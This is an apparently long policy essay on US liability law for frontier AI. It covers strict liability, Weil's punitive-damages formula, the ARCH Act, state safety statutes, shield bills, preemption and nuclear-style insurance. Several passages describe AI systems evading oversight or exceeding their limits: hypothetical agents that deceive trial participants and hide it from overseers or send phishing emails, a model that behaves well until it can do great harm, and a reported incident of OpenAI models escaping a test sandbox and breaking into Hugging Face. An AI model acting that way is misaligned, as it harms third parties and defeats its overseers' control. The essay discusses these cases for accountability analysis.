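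Negligence gives developers a weaker incentive to improve safety than strict liability does, because a company that follows established safety practice will usually escape liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that only strict liability rewards companies for inventing better practices. He thinks this matters because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable models safe. Under strict liability, a jury also wouldn't need to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, although a claimant would still have to prove that the model caused her injury.

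Weil helped to design a limited version, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. It would let victims recover from the developer when an AI agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and when neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. This could cover an agent that is told to start a profitable internet business and then sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. A New York bill, described in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using them. It was in committee in January 2026.

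### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts could also impose strict liability without a new statute, by treating the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, recommends this because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do. The judge decides the question, not the jury. Many states follow the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of 1977, which lists six factors:

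- whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to people or property;
- whether the resulting harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it is appropriate to the place where it happens; and
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The likely size of the harm is the factor that favors the claimant most, since a model that helped someone start an epidemic could contribute to millions of deaths. The degree of risk is harder to establish because no frontier model has caused a disaster on that scale, and courts usually apply the doctrine to activities with a record of accidents, such as blasting.

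Claimants can also reasonably argue that care can't eliminate the risk. After OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argued that safeguards on AI systems this complex are bound to be imperfect. But he also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of the breaches, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable for a leak near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented it and negligence law was adequate. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, not of data theft or financial loss.

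A judge could find that training frontier models is a common activity even though few companies do it. The Third Restatement of 2010 treats electricity supply as common even if one company serves a whole town, because its wires reach most homes. Common usage defeats a claim under that Restatement, whereas under the 1977 list it only counts against the claimant. Ramakrishnan expects common usage to become a bigger obstacle as more companies learn to build dangerous models.

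The place of the activity matters less for AI than for blasting, which is safer in a desert than in a city. A model can do damage thousands of miles from the data centre that runs it. The place might still matter if a company tested a model's hacking skills on computers connected to the internet.

The value of AI to the community may be the hardest factor for claimants to overcome. Ryan Calo gave it to Axios as his reason for doubting that courts would impose strict liability. A claimant could reply that the judge should weigh the value of releasing a model that can design pathogens, not the value of AI in general. But the same model may also help design vaccines.

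The Third Restatement replaces the six factors with a shorter test. According to Weil's summary in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when "all actors" take reasonable care. The phrase "all actors" excludes most misuse, because a terrorist who makes a pathogen isn't taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous things. In a 1985 suit against a gun maker, for example, Oregon's Supreme Court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use. The doctrine therefore fits a model that does harm on its own better than one that a criminal misuses.

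Weil accepts that applying the doctrine to AI would extend it significantly. A state legislature could make that extension unnecessary by imposing strict liability by statute.

### Why a developer may ignore the largest losses

Even perfectly enforced strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, which is much larger for catastrophes. Suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion in damages, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million a year.

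A precaution that removed the risk for $300 million a year would be well worth having, because it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But a developer that cared only about money would decline it, because it would avoid only $100 million of liability.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. After the worst of these, no court would be left to hear a claim. Compulsory insurance would increase the money available for compensation, but no insurer is likely to cover $1 trillion.

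### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make the developer pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces others into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. Some participants fall ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but a system that would do this might have done something much worse given the chance.

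Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a 10% chance each year of facing such a case, with losses of $10 million. To close the $900 million gap, punitive damages have to average that much a year, which means $9 billion per case ($900 million divided by 10%). The $300 million precaution would then save the developer money, provided that juries wouldn't award punitive damages against a developer that had removed the danger.

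In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for the punitive damages in a particular case:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N, the expected harm for which the developer couldn't pay, is $900 million here. CP, the claimants' compensatory damages, is $10 million. CT, the total compensable harm the developer could expect to cause, is $1 million (10% of $10 million). CP divided by CT is therefore 10.

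EP measures how closely the claimant's injury is connected to the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms the developer causes. If there is only one kind of case, EP and EA are equal, and the formula gives $9 billion.

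The result depends heavily on CT. Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, which would make it $10 million in this example instead of $1 million. The award would then fall to $900 million. With a 10% chance of a case, the developer would expect to pay only $90 million a year in punitive damages and would again refuse the precaution. The same problem affects the figures in his 2024 article, where 100 trial participants lose $100,000 each and the system has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. He sets total punitive damages at $2 billion, which equals the expected harm. That is enough only if such a case was certain to arise. If the chance was 10%, the award should be $20 billion.

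Estimating N is harder still. Weil would have experts test whether the model could cause each type of catastrophe and estimate how likely that was. The jury would then estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when training or releasing the model. Disagreement between experts could change the award enormously. If the yearly risk in the earlier example was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $900 million, not $9 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks when they decide how strict to be, and that they have less information because no system has yet failed. That is a fair point, but a regulator can revise a safety rule more easily than a court can correct a $9 billion judgment.

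### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

An award of $9 billion for a $10 million loss is 900 times the compensatory damages. The US Supreme Court has held that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it overturned $2 million in punitive damages for the buyer of a repainted car who had lost $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At a ratio of nine to one, punitive damages for the $10 million loss would be $90 million, which is 1% of the award under Weil's formula.

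The limit isn't absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. This resembles Weil's reasoning about near misses. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that potential harm counts only if it would fall on the claimant, and that a jury can't punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Almost all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on such people.

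Weil hopes that legislatures will act where courts hesitate. Legislatures could abolish the traditional requirement that the defendant was malicious or reckless, which would otherwise block punitive damages in most AI cases, but they couldn't remove the constitutional limit on those damages. A state might instead collect the money as a civil penalty, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Unless the Supreme Court changes course, Weil's remedy could close only a small part of the gap.

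### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is a template for state legislatures. It classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous, so a court wouldn't have to apply the Restatement test. It also covers harm during development, which product liability often doesn't cover. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

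Strict liability would apply only to catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold if they come from one event or from a single developer's models over any twelve months. A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 100 people in separate accidents within a year would qualify. This is broader than the usual meaning of "catastrophe", and a widely used chatbot could reach the threshold through rare mistakes. A widow would also have to show that at least 99 other people had died, which might be harder than proving that the developer was careless.

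The bill sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, with the figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes this as a test for the model, but the bill's text applies it to the company. Once a company has carried out one training run of that size, the bill can also cover its smaller models if they have a broad range of abilities and are capable of causing a catastrophe. A company that has never carried out such a run would not be covered, even if it built an equally dangerous model with less computation.

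If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the whole loss. Suppose one company trains a model, another improves its ability to write code, and the model disables a power grid. The victims could collect full damages from either company, which could then recover a share from the other. Liability would also extend to a developer whose model another company distilled, meaning that the other company trained its own model on the original's outputs. The original developer could avoid liability if a jury found its contribution too remote to be a proximate cause.

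Under the bill, for five years after publishing a model's weights, a developer would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or a modified version causes, no matter who is running it. For models that stay on the developer's servers, the bill has no foreseeability requirement and no five-year limit, but victims would have to sue within six years of discovering their injury.

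The bill exempts deployers, cloud providers, users and universities, unless they are part of the developer's corporate group and share its management of AI development. Other laws would still apply to them, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could face a negligence claim. The Institute wants to stop developers from using contracts to pass their liability on to smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. The bill therefore voids any clause that requires another company to reimburse a frontier developer for damages under the bill.

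It would also override clauses that send victims to private arbitration. Federal law protects arbitration agreements, so courts may strike down that part. In *Marmet v. Brown* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a West Virginia rule that kept injury and death claims against nursing homes out of arbitration. But most victims of a catastrophe would not have signed a contract with the developer.

The bill is less clear about crimes committed with a model. The Institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of the danger, but the bill covers only harm "caused by" a model. After an attack, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. If legislators want the bill to cover misuse, they should say so expressly.

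### Innovation and open models

Critics of strict liability often compare AI to other technologies that people build on. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a power company is liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer misuses electricity. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a power company can't tell how a customer uses electricity, whereas a developer that runs its own model can often detect and refuse a request for help with a weapon.

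Ramakrishnan gives a more difficult example, in which a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and robs somebody's crypto wallet. Hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for that. Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, but he doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid on its own would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. The ARCH Act largely avoids this problem because it focuses on the size of the harm. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also opposes strict liability for AI in general but accepts that activities with catastrophic potential may need their own legislation.

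Weil answers the innovation objection by arguing that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its benefits. That would be true if the developer received all the benefits. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer $500 million, save patients another $3 billion and cause $1 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $2.5 billion from its release, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $500 million, so it would keep the model off the market. Ramakrishnan thinks something similar has probably happened with vaccines. Weil would cover the developer's shortfall with a subsidy, although such subsidies are hard to design.

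Strict liability would be hardest on developers of open models, because they may earn little from a download and can't withdraw the copies. The public may gain a lot from these models, since independent researchers can study them and defenders can use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability will become less attractive as dangerous models spread, because one more open model will then add little to what attackers already have. The ARCH Act would also burden American developers more than Chinese ones in practice, because a US judgment is hard to enforce in China.

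Open models can also contribute to harm that no liability rule would cover. Weil imagines that Chinese companies learn from an open model released by Meta, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model injures someone. Meta would have contributed to the injury, but no court would make it pay. He therefore thinks open models may need some direct regulation.

### Losses beyond what any developer can pay

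Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that strict liability can fail to encourage caution about the catastrophes for which Weil and the Institute want it. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the cautious release would cause $1 trillion of damage and the more profitable one $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the cautious release. Under negligence, its lawyers would at least have an argument for caution to take to management.

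The ARCH Act doesn't solve this problem, because it has no rules on punitive damages or insurance. It would work best for losses between $1 billion and the most a developer can pay. Above that amount, a bigger disaster costs the developer nothing extra. The bill preserves negligence claims, but this doesn't restore the incentive to be careful, because a careful developer would still be strictly liable. Joint liability helps only a little, since three companies with $100 billion each could pay less than a third of a $1 trillion loss.

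Weil's punitive damages would make the more dangerous release more expensive, because N would be larger. But most of his near misses fall outside the ARCH Act. The deceptive drug trial, with $10 million of losses and no mass casualties, is far below the Act's thresholds, so its victims would have to rely on other law.

The remedy also depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of the $10 million case fell from 10% to 5% a year while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same, Weil's formula would double the award to $18 billion. Below 0.9% a year, the award would exceed the developer's $100 billion, and the judgment-proof problem would return. A developer that found a cheap way to prevent all the small cases would pay no punitive damages, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil acknowledges this danger, which is greatest for a model that behaves well until it has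 a chance to do enormous harm.

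## State safety statutes and the proposal to shield developers

State legislatures have so far preferred disclosure to strict liability. California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none of the three lets victims sue over a breach. A bill in Illinois would have protected developers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, the reverse of the ARCH Act. Several proposals in Congress would override state AI laws, which could also affect victims' tort claims.

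### What the three statutes require

The main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about the risks it finds and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

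The three texts are similar because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators first passed a version that banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

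| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (framework and audits from 2028) |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
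| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Private right of action for victims | None in the text | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it, whereas the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual revenue.

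California's statute, in AGORA's copy, doesn't expressly rule out a private right of action. But only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the statute gives a private claim only to employees whom a developer punishes for reporting dangers. A court would therefore be unlikely to infer a claim for victims.

All three statutes preserve existing remedies, so a developer that complies with them can still lose a negligence case. New York's also preserves a developer's ability to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

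### Who checks the developers

California has no systematic way to verify that developers comply with SB 53. The Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out.

Illinois requires a yearly audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material failure to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. When Governor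 JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, he said the alternative was to let a few companies "push the costs and detriments onto ordinary people", quoted in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers as little trouble as possible. The statute's standards for audits are vague, and it gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed ones. The audit tests whether a developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Bullock's example of a weak framework is xAI's, which describes the company's safety practices in such cursory and general terms that an auditor could truthfully report full compliance by any company with a similar document.

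The audit may still help victims by producing evidence. A developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Illinois exempts the state's own copies from its freedom of information law, but a claimant could demand the developer's copy in discovery. If the auditor found that the developer had skipped a promised test, the developer would have trouble justifying that to a jury.

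### How a breach could prove negligence

A victim who can't sue directly over the breach of a safety statute can still use the breach in an ordinary negligence claim. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, the breach can itself prove carelessness. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without legally required lights died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that the unexcused lack of lights was negligence in itself, so the jury could not treat it as reasonable.

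The effect of violating a safety statute on a negligence claim depends on the state. In New York, violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty generally establishes negligence. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. In Illinois, a violation is only evidence of negligence, and a jury can still find that the defendant took enough care.

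The statute must also be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the claimant. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a shipowner broke a law that required separate pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. Although pens would have saved the sheep, the claimant lost because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading between animals.

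Most people harmed by AI would struggle to rely on the three frontier statutes, because the statutes weren't meant to prevent their kind of injury. All three deal with catastrophic risks and use the threshold in California's SB 53 of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A family whose son died after months of conversation with a chatbot couldn't easily argue that SB 53 was meant to prevent his death.

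Suppose a developer's framework promises that outsiders will test whether each new model can help make biological weapons. The developer skips the tests to meet a release date, and an attacker uses the model to poison 80 people. The victims have a plausible case for negligence per se. Had the attack poisoned only 20 people, they could still argue that the harm was of the same kind on a smaller scale. The developer would reply that the statute exists to inform the public, and could quote the California legislature's stated intent "to create more transparency". The victims have a good answer, because the statute requires the developer to follow its framework as well as publish it.

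The victims would still have to prove that the skipped tests would have prevented the attack. A breach of a paperwork duty would help them even less, since a late incident report or a missing web page will rarely cause an injury.

The developer writes the framework that it can be sued for breaking. A developer that promises thorough tests therefore risks more liability than one that promises to "consider" them, which gives developers a reason to make vague promises. New York's text may limit this problem, because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and a state office can write further rules.

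### Why OpenAI didn't have to report its escaped models

California's reporting duty didn't apply when OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury from stolen model weights, death or injury from a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The break-in injured nobody and fell far below the catastrophe threshold.

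The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It doesn't require a victim, and it excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test. That is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. A better argument for the company is that its models got out by exploiting a software flaw and moving from machine to machine, which isn't obviously deception.

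New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their 72-hour deadlines wouldn't have applied either. Even a report might not have helped Hugging Face, because reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records law, and the statutes don't require the developer to tell the victim. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but doesn't consider the work finished.

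### The Illinois bill to shield developers

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

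To qualify for the shield, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. It loses the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Victims who could prove only carelessness would lose their claims against a developer that qualified.

Suppose a developer runs every test in its protocol, but its staff carelessly misread one result, and the model then helps a terrorist kill 150 people. Under existing law, the families could argue that a competent team would have noticed the danger. Under SB 3444, they would have no claim, because the mistake wasn't reckless. If the attack had killed 60 people and injured nobody else, the families could sue, so the developer would be legally better off if its mistake had killed more people.

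The conditions for the shield are also easy to meet. The protocol needs only a high-level summary of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards. It has to state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the risks, so a developer could comply by saying that they won't. No agency has to approve the protocol. The developer must describe how it will monitor a model after release, but it wouldn't automatically lose the shield for failing to do so.

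A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code in 2025, so they would probably have qualified with little extra work. Signing the code does not protect them from damages claims in the EU.

Four committee deadlines passed without a vote on the bill. *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's status page for the bill, shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The Senate passed SB 315 the same month.

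### Dean Ball's exchange

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers that chose to join would undergo yearly audits, and in return nobody could sue them in tort over their customers' misuse of a model. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that ignored violations.

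Ball's shield is narrower than SB 3444 in that it doesn't cover harm a model does on its own, but it has no minimum number of victims. SB 3444 would not have affected the widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped the Florida State University gunman plan his attack. Ball's proposal would have blocked her claim if OpenAI had been certified, unless she could prove gross negligence or worse. She would then be left with a claim against the gunman, who is unlikely to be able to pay.

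### The arguments over a shield

Developers can't know how a jury in one of fifty states will judge their safety tests several years from now. Ball's certifiers would tell them in advance what to do, and specialists could revise the standards faster than courts can develop the law. The protection would also give developers a reason to accept standards and audits they could otherwise refuse.

A shield could also remove the reason a company's lawyers have, under negligence law, to prefer fewer tests. If thorough testing protected the company from lawsuits, its test records would help it instead of its opponents. This is probably the best argument for Ball's proposal, but it is a much weaker argument for SB 3444, which doesn't specify how thorough the tests have to be.

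However, a shielded developer has little financial reason to do more than the conditions require. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would reduce the risk of a $10 billion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.25%. It would prevent $25 million of expected harm, so omitting it would be negligent under the Hand formula, though perhaps not reckless. A developer that could afford the damages and expected to pay them would save money by installing the safeguard. Under SB 3444, it could leave the safeguard out of its protocol and keep the $20 million.

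Ball's certifiers could require the safeguard, but only if they were strict. Bullock writes that under the Illinois audit law, only the uncertain prospect of tort liability would eventually discourage developers from hiring lenient auditors. Ball's proposal would weaken that deterrent, because even a lenient organisation's certificate would protect a developer from misuse claims. The government would have to identify the bad certifiers, and would need its own experts to do so.

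Neither proposal creates a fund for the people who would lose their claims. Even if a shield makes disasters rarer, as supporters can argue, it wouldn't help the victims of those that still happen. The lack of a fund is most serious for SB 3444, which would remove negligence claims in the cases where the most people need compensation.

### Proposals to override state law

Congress can displace both the state safety statutes and state tort law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would replace the three state statutes with similar national duties and require developers to hire reviewers licensed by a federal agency. In return, it would block other state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's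 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The licensed reviewers resemble Ball's certifiers, but under the draft their approval wouldn't protect developers from lawsuits. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would preserve common law (judge-made) remedies, including product liability claims, so an ordinary negligence claim should survive. A state statute like the ARCH Act is more likely to be preempted, because it singles out frontier developers and covers harm during training. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which makes it hard to predict how courts would read it. He wants Congress to pass a version with narrower preemption.

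Courts can block common-law claims even when a statute expressly preserves them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a crash argued that her car should have had an airbag. The federal car safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court blocked her claim because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. If a federal agency deliberately gave AI developers a choice of safeguards, a developer could make the same argument against a victim who said it should have chosen a different one.

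Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risk. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, said the model's escape from its developer's test that week was an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

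A March 2026 discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It would also let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn, much as the AI LEAD Act would. People in states with weak product liability law could gain more from the new right to sue than they would lose from preemption.

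Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty would help victims directly only if they could sue over a breach. The power to block models could even weaken victims' legal position. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter prevented an injured patient from suing over its design under state law. The result depended on the wording of the medical device statute, which bars states from adding their own safety "requirements". If an AI statute had similar wording, federal clearance of a model could protect its developer from state-law claims.

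Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none of the preemption proposals appears to have become law by early December. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The New York and Illinois statutes will take effect on 1 January unless Congress acts within weeks.

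## The view that liability should be capped, insured and placed on one party

Illinois's SB 3444 would have excused developers from paying for many catastrophes without making them set money aside for the victims. Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the law should treat catastrophic AI accidents much as it treats nuclear ones. His proposal would also limit developers' liability, but on much tougher terms. The developer alone would be liable, even without proof of fault, up to a fixed amount, and would have to carry insurance.

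The scheme would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define them by the size of the loss, the way the model failed, the weapon involved or the target, such as a power grid. Because near misses count, a widow wouldn't have to show that 99 people besides her husband had died, as she might under the ARCH Act.

Trout supports the cap mainly because insurance would be prohibitively expensive without one. He also doubts that unlimited liability adds much safety. He expects liability above perhaps $200 billion to make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care. Making one party liable reduces litigation and lets insurers commit all their capacity to that party, instead of insuring the developer, the cloud provider and the deployer against the same disaster.

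### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were refusing to build reactors without affordable insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

The Act first directs claims to one source of money. International conventions make a reactor's operator the only party that victims can sue. American law achieves nearly the same result because the operator's insurance also covers anyone else who is liable, such as the reactor's designer. If the regulator declares an accident "extraordinary", the defendants lose most of their defences, including the defence that they were careful.

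Private insurance pays first after a nuclear accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, reactor owners must buy $500 million of cover for each site, which is a limit for the site's lifetime. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the cover.

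If the damage exceeds $500 million, every US reactor owner has to contribute, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this layer as the industry's self-insurance. Each owner owes an equal share per reactor, up to about $158 million, and pays it in yearly instalments after the accident. With 95 reactors, the layer provides up to about $15 billion.

A surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor, can add another $750 million, which brings total liability to its limit of about $16.3 billion. Above that amount, Congress has committed only to consider whether the victims need more help.

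The private insurance layer has worked well. During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and they later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They spent about $71 million in total, including legal costs, so the other reactor owners never had to contribute. The regulator decided that the accident wasn't "extraordinary", so defendants kept their legal defences. The larger layers, which matter most for the comparison with AI, have not been tested.

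### The same layers applied to a $50 billion AI loss

Suppose Congress has put five frontier developers into a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Each must buy $2 billion of insurance and pay up to $6 billion, plus a 5% surcharge, after an accident at any of the five. These limits are invented for illustration. An AI agent then escapes from a test, disables safety equipment in factories and hospitals, and causes $50 billion of injuries and property damage.

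| Layer | Nuclear accident | Invented AI scheme | Paid toward the $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Industry pool | $158 million × 95 reactors = $15 billion | $6 billion × 5 developers = $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Surcharge | $7.9 million × 95 = $0.75 billion | $300 million × 5 = $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Above the cap | Congress decides | Congress decides | Nothing guaranteed |

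The victims would receive $33.5 billion, or 67% of their losses, without having to prove carelessness. The responsible developer would pay $6.3 billion, while its four competitors would pay $25.2 billion for an accident they didn't cause. The pool would also be more fragile than the nuclear one, because the bankruptcy of one of the five developers would remove a fifth of its money, whereas the nuclear pool loses only about 1% if an owner can't pay the contribution for its reactor.

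Some developers could now pay more than this scheme would demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand. Victims who won an uncapped claim against a company that rich might recover the whole $50 billion. They couldn't count on it, because Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and a disaster might drive away its customers. Even so, a cap would have to be high to be worthwhile.

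Trout accepts this in principle, since he wants the cap to be well above what the liable company could pay. For Anthropic, that would mean more than $131 billion. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company. Developers or the government would therefore have to provide most of the money under an adequate cap.

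### How an insurer could make a developer safer

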